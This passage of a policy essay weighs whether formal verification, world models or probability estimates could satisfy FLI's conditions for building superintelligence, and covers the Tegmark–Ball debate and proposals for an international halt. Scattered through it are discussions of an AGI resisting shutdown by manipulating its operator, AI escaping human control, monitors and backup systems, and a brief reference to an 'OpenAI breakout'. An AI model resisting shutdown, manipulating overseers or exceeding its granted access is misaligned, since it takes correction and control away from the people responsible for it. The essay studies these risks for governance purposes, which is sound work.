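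In pure mathematics, AI has since produced far longer proofs. Bursuc and colleagues note that by August 2025, a system called Seed-Prover had proved 78% of a set of past olympiad problems stated in formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Omohundro wrote in 2024 that experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which it has since done.

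The Riemann hypothesis is nevertheless unusually well suited to proof. It concerns the zeros of a single function and takes only a few lines to state once that function is defined. Mathematicians agree on what those lines mean, and nobody has to check the definition against measurements. A proof that an AGI is safe would need a definition of "safe" and a description of the people, machines and institutions the AGI could affect. Claude's proof does not show that AI can write either of these.

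Dickson illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, which also depended on the weather, the parachute and the electronics. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%.

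### Specifying harm

An AGI is harder to specify than a synthesiser because it can act in so many ways. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification needs a detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way of reading its beliefs. Developers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system may find harmful actions that the measure rates as safe.

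A commenter under Dickson's essay shows that the problem exists even in pure software. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the programmer would have to describe every system on the internet that the program might reach.

Omohundro pointed out that engineers build bridges without a general definition of harm. They follow design rules, and an AI could prove that a new bridge meets them. Another commenter answered that these rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. The objection is strong because the case for proof over testing rests on the presence of an adversary. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary and would need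 to become much stricter.

FLI's specifications for tier 3 vary a lot in difficulty. A kill-switch specification can require the power to drop within a second of a signal, and the proof is about a circuit. It is much harder to specify that an AGI will never resist being turned off. An AGI could resist by persuading its operator that switching it off would be a mistake, and a specification that rules this out has to distinguish manipulation from honest advice.

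Ammann would use the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists can describe well, but she considers it unpromising for chatbots because formally specifying safety "seems intractable" for natural language. FLI's rules do not exempt chatbots. Most of the systems that could reach tier 3 are general assistants that work through language, so they would need the kind of specification that she does not expect anyone to write.

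### Models of the world

Even a perfect specification must refer to a model of the world, and every model leaves something out. Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still be reliable. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but if it is right, a proof can depend on it. She also proposes monitors that compare the model with what is happening and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The developer then has to prove only that the AI never puts the system in a state from which the backup cannot recover it, which is easier than proving that everything the AI does is safe.

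A backup should work well for a power grid, where engineers know the safe state and can return to it. It is less clear what the backup would be for an AGI that has already given someone dangerous advice. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, given that Ammann wants the approach to contain AIs capable of exploiting it. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be reliable, but it would classify almost no useful conversation as safe.

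Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is an hour and ε is one in a million. Over a year, or 8,760 steps, the probability that the guarantee fails could be nearly 1%. To reduce that probability to one in a million per year, ε would have to be about one in nine billion.

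Someone has to justify that figure. If the developer tried to do so by checking the model's predictions against what happens, the observations would take about three million years by the earlier arithmetic. A well-established theory can provide better justification, as it does for much of circuit design, where centuries of experiments support the underlying physics. There is no comparable theory of how people and institutions respond to an AGI.

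Designers can also overlook physical effects in the hardware. Omohundro himself mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until nearby bits flip. A proof that assumes memory stores bits perfectly would miss it. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann would solve this with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which seems feasible but also requires securing the factories.

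Ammann's most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and hers at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not help a developer who has to satisfy a regulator, because an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

### Getting the knowledge out of a network

The plan also depends on turning what a neural network has learned into code. Tegmark's evidence in 2023 was a small network that he and Ziming Liu had trained to add binary numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and generated a Python program that did the same thing. Tegmark and Liu proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

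Addition is a favourable case because it has a short algorithm and an exact specification. People train neural networks for tasks such as translation largely because nobody can write down the rules. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some neural networks will remain in use and people will have to deal with their risks another way. He thinks verifying the networks directly is no easier, because even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the available tools.

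Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may have to be an AGI before it can turn much of what it knows into code, since humans are the only animals that can, and that by then it may be too late. By 2025 Tegmark saw this link between intelligence and coding as a reason for hope. "Cats can't code," he said, and he conjectured that more intelligent networks can extract a larger share of their knowledge. The trend may well be real, since models now write far better code than they did in 2023. But writing excellent new software does not show that a model can translate its own judgement into software. The conjecture also does not solve the problem of timing, because the most capable networks would have to exist before anyone could replace them with verified code.

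Omohundro's aims in the 2024 discussion were narrower than the goal in the 2023 paper's subtitle, "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". He said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, with provable limits on the hardware that AI runs on. Tegmark's group has a similar project to formally verify the messaging app Signal. These goals are realistic because the specifications mostly concern software and locks. Secure hardware could also stop an AGI from using more computing power than its owners allow, but it would not make the AGI's advice honest.

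### Proofs that it cannot be done

Some researchers argue that the obstacles are fundamental. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under strict definitions in which a safe system never makes a false claim and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. A developer could avoid this result by building a system that declines some tasks people can do, and few users would mind. The paper's definition of safety also concerns truthfulness, and a system could make a false claim while remaining under human control.

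Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. Engineers still solve many practical NP-complete problems every day, including when they verify chips. Omohundro similarly answers the argument that no program can verify all others by arguing that designers need to verify only the systems they have built to be verifiable. These theorems rule out a universal method, but they don't show that a particular well-designed system must lack a proof.

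### A limit on the probability instead

If a developer can't produce a full proof, they might still prove that the chance of harm is below some limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this. It requires a model of the world, a specification and a verifier, and the verifier can provide a reliable upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification. In some cases it can provide an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. A proven upper limit could satisfy Aguirre's rules but not FLI's.

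Dickson had accused supporters of promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the 2024 paper asks only for a measurable limit. Dickson answered that a 1% chance of making a bioweapon would not reassure anyone, and that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one with 100%. He is right that a weaker guarantee saves little work on the model or the specification, but it lets a developer include uncertainty about both in the result, which a yes-or-no proof cannot do.

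Later work has focused on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their surroundings that people can also analyse formally, and it cites research in which the learned model's error can be measured. The proposal is still a research agenda. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that a model that predicts accurately may still be unsafe to rely on, because errors in memory, planning or later updates can lead to dangerous decisions.

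In May 2025, Tegmark proposed something less demanding than a proof. He and three of his students at MIT asked AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to a newspaper report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports that Tegmark puts the threat from a highly advanced AI at 90%. He wants several companies to do the calculation so that their agreement creates political pressure for safety measures.

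Compton's example shows why theory can be more useful than testing. To confirm his odds by testing at 95% confidence, physicists would have had to set off about nine million bombs without igniting the atmosphere. He could calculate the odds instead because physicists understood the relevant reactions. AI companies have no equivalent theory of how an AGI would behave, so their estimates would depend heavily on their assumptions. If they all made the same assumptions, agreement among their estimates would be weak evidence that they were right.

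A rough estimate of the risk could still be enough to stop a project. If several careful estimates fell between 10% and 90%, a regulator could refuse approval without knowing which was right. To approve a system under a limit of one in a million, the regulator would need an estimate accurate to within a tiny fraction of a percent, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one for an AGI.

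## Whether the condition amounts to a ban

Nobody can yet produce the evidence FLI asks for, so requiring it would stop the most advanced AI work for now. Critics say it would stop the work for good. According to *Debating Superintelligence*, from the debate-education site DebateUS, developers cannot cleanly meet either of the conditions in FLI's Statement, which therefore "functionally encodes a permanent ban". Lawmakers have since taken up FLI's idea, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain.

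### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a more complicated objection. He debated the Statement with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast in November 2025, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball first argues that a law against superintelligence has to define it, and he expects any definition to cover systems that people want. He imagines an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes better code than anyone and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. FLI's own tiers support his worry, because Claude Fable probably belongs in the tier that requires a formal proof before release, although few people would call it superintelligent.

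Ball also thinks the condition is circular, because researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and test them in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a prohibition, only a specially authorised group could do that, and it would have a monopoly. In his written reaction to the Statement, which the Marketing AI Institute quotes, he calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He fears tyranny more than any other outcome, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely.

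Ball's objection is almost the opposite of DebateUS's. In an online exchange, he said that his concern was the "until proven safe" part, and that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement and reproduces the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. But if Ball meant it, he objects less to the ban than to the condition for lifting it, because whoever does the permitted research would control the technology.

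The circularity is a problem for the Statement, which would prohibit development. It is less of a problem for FLI's safety standards, under which a company could train an AGI with an approved plan and use tests on it to support an application for release. Tegmark's 2024 essay has the problem in the most important case, because he wants the guarantee before development for any AGI that might be uncontrollable.

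Ball's remaining worry is that a regulator might never approve a model. He would not be concerned if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expects all nine justices would vote no. But he thinks a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. Ball also thinks approval systems are hard to change once people depend on them. He says many diseases need personalised treatment, but the FDA still tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, partly because the people who run the trials have an interest in keeping them. This is one way temporary restraint could become permanent, a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in November 2026.

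Etzioni and Tegmark disagree about whether human error or the AI was to blame for the OpenAI breakout, although Etzioni reports that they agreed AI systems should get only the access they need. The answer affects how hard the condition would be to meet. If human error was to blame, a regulator might mainly have to require better access controls, which companies already know how to build. If the AI was to blame, a developer would also have to show how it will behave when the controls fail.

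### Tegmark's reply

In the debate, Tegmark defended a looser condition than the Statement's. He said a law would list harms that society won't accept, without needing to define superintelligence. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was unlikely enough to cause those harms. If it couldn't make a convincing case that its system would not overthrow the US government, the regulator would tell it, "Come back when you can." The first company to succeed would make a lot of money, so he expects the leading AI companies to spend far more on safety than they do now, which he estimates is about 1% of their budgets. Meanwhile, they could keep selling controllable tools such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

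Ball replied that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker has to show that the turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards and that its suppliers manage risk properly, not that its plane will never crash. Tegmark accepted this and said the government only needs the overall result, such as the average number of flying hours between failures. But he did not answer Ball's harder question of what positive claim a developer could make about a system that can do almost anything. He did say he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government.

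Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The actual number is about 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug. This history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does, because Kelsey did not have to prove that the drug was harmful, and her refusal didn't end the search for new medicines.

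Tegmark also gave inconsistent limits for nuclear reactors. He told Ball that a builder must show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years, a hundred times looser than the limit in *The Hopium Wars*. A difference that large could determine whether an AI company can ever meet the condition.

Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself, which is fair. Tegmark did say that its vagueness was deliberate, because campaigners first build public support for a ban and experts then work out the details. In the online exchange, he gave child labour as an example. The comparison fails in one respect, because FLI has to define what would end the prohibition as well as what it forbids. Opponents of child labour only had to define what was forbidden, since they never meant to allow it again.

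### A long halt without a proof

Other campaigners openly want a long halt and don't make its end depend on a proof. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

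They say the halt could last for decades, and that even five years might not be enough. Their conditions for ending it "may include" a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. These conditions don't require a mathematical proof, but the two governments that initially control the agreement's executive council would have great discretion over when to lift the halt.

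Ball's objections still apply to this plan. Researchers would have to build up their record without training larger models, and the global project resembles the monopoly he fears. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of the agreement could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in building an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it.

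Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, makes a simpler demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). In the article, published in September, he urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", and the opening summary attaches no condition for ending the prohibition. The notes to his podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, describe a ban on AI that can "outsmart and overpower humans". A developer could argue that a provably controllable system can't overpower anyone and is therefore outside the ban. But that wording doesn't require a government to agree, or to review the ban after a set period.

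### Whether the advocates expect anyone to meet it

The charge that the condition is a hidden ban would be strongest if FLI's leaders believed nobody could meet it. Aguirre comes close to that belief in *Keep the Future Human*, where he calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable" and writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". Yet in the same essay he would exempt provably safe systems from strict liability, and he suggests that an international agency could raise the compute cap for them.

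These positions are compatible if the near-impossibility applies only to AI built the way companies build it now. But Aguirre also says humanity may eventually choose to develop "more sovereign systems" that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". He says humanity as a whole should make that choice, and only after it has gained enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern such systems. People would not control these systems the way they control a tool, so the condition for building them would be a collective decision to give up some control. A proof of controllability could not replace that decision.

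His later essay, *Control Inversion*, leaves much less room for an exception. It defines meaningful human control by five properties: people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre argues that this level of control over a superintelligence is "essentially unattainable", because people would be trying to restrain something faster and more strategic than they are, and competition would push companies to hand over more decisions. Even a perfectly aligned system, he writes, would think too fast for people to follow. He compares its overseer to a chief executive who experiences one week for every fifty that pass at the company.

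The only remaining exception is that control "might theoretically exist" through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable gradually, which would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. The earlier essay's safe harbour had also accepted a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. Aguirre's argument about speed makes even the remaining route doubtful, since a proof that the off switch works would not help a slow overseer understand what the system is doing. The later essay recommends no policy, so it doesn't change FLI's official conditions. But it suggests that FLI's president expects far less from proof than its chair did in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe AGI would "soon be technically feasible".

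Some signatories never saw the Statement as temporary. One, writing for the South African site Stuff, contrasts it with the 2023 pause and calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". In FLI's launch release, Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral and "completely unnecessary". Safety evidence alone would not answer his moral objection, though public support for going ahead could outweigh it.

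### Which documents amount to a ban

Developers can meet some of FLI's conditions by doing more work on the systems they already build, while others would require a different kind of AI. A condition might also be impossible to meet, or it might let governments declare it met or unmet as they choose.

| Document | What would allow the work to go ahead | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, 2023 | Audited safety protocols | Effort, unless auditors take "beyond a reasonable doubt" very strictly |
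| *The Hopium Wars*, 2024 | Quantitative guarantees | Probably a different kind of AI, if the guarantee has to come before development |
| FLI's standards, tiers 1 and 2 | Audits or an approved risk assessment | Effort, though in tier 2 also the risk that regulators authorise |
| FLI's standards, tier 3 | Formal verification | A different kind of AI |
| FLI's standards, tier 4 | International agreement to lift the cap | Political judgement |
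| FLI's Statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Political judgement, since nobody is named to decide |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | Consensus and buy-in for superintelligence; nothing for some banned designs | Political judgement; no way out for the banned designs |

FLI's rule for tier 3 works like a requirement that cars have no exhaust emissions, which would ban petrol cars but allow electric ones. The rule would keep today's neural networks off the market if they are strong enough for tier 3, but it would allow verified software. It is a ban for the companies that make those networks, and it becomes one for everybody if verified software can never do the same work. Nobody has shown that it can't, because the known impossibility theorems don't rule out a well-designed system. Aguirre's view of superintelligence comes closest to an impossible condition, but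 FLI doesn't use it as the test in any document.

The documents that rely on political judgement are the most open to the charge that their condition amounts to a ban, because a government could refuse forever without giving a reason. Governments under commercial pressure could also do the opposite and announce a consensus that barely exists. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can ever prove superintelligence safe and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That is a sensible reading of the Statement, but the Statement doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

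### Where the two sides part

Tegmark puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, while Ball puts it on whoever wants a new approval system, because computers and the internet brought large benefits without one. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Yet he accepts that lawsuits are useless against extinction and that extreme risks are a classic reason for regulating in advance. Their remaining disagreement is largely about probability. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark puts the chance that people will lose control above 90% if nothing like an FDA for AI exists.

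Neither figure is well supported. Tegmark cites a calculation he did with three MIT students, in which a leading method for supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. This is evidence against that method, and the result depends on the model they chose. Ball's reasons are that he has seen no convincing account of how extinction would happen, and that he expects companies would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that thalidomide's makers would also have held it back if they had known it was harmful.

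Whether a delay seems worthwhile depends largely on which probability is used. If losing control would kill all 8 billion people, the expected toll at Ball's probability is 800,000 deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in five days. A halt would then not be worthwhile if it postponed cures that would save more people. At 90%, the expected toll is 7.2 billion, or well over a century of deaths at the current rate, and a 20-year delay is easy to justify. The comparison leaves out future generations and assumes that a halt would remove the risk completely, but it shows why the two men can agree on many facts and still support opposite policies.

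How much tools can do in the meantime also matters. In his chapter on tool AI at Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says people can get "(almost) everything" they want without AGI. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, concede that their halt gives up beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Their limit on training would probably have prevented the models behind this year's mathematical discoveries. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, however, argues that delay gives society more time to prepare. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his co-author Thomas Larsen wants to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. An open-ended prohibition could delay development for much longer.

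A scientific consensus may be hard to recognise even if it arrives. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, and the other 62% gave a lower chance. If "broad consensus" meant three-fifths of researchers and "safe" meant a risk below 10%, one could argue that the field had already met the Statement's scientific condition two years before FLI wrote it. The field would have been far from meeting the condition if the thresholds were nine-tenths of researchers and a risk below 1%.

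Choosing only the most concerned experts wouldn't guarantee a consensus. In an August 2026 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yet Irving is also very concerned. In October, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If his title is right, the evidence that could produce a consensus might arrive only after someone has built the system. A record of solved problems, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would at least give observers something to check beforehand.

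Even a well-defined condition would fail if rivals ignored it. Tegmark thinks China would comply out of self-interest, because its leaders would not let a company build something that could overthrow them. He cites Elon Musk's account of warning Chinese officials about this in 2023, and says China introduced its first AI rules within a month. But China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's visit that May. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, also thinks China's leaders probably worry that AI could destabilise society, but he warns that there may be little time to engage with them. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true if governments believe the danger is real, but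 a government that shared Ball's estimate might take the risk.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement that relies on inspections rather than goodwill. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by just the two countries would gain perhaps two years. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The ban on research is needed because better algorithms would otherwise make these inspections ineffective. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. A halt lasting decades would require the United States and China to monitor thousands of each other's researchers as well as each other's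 chips.
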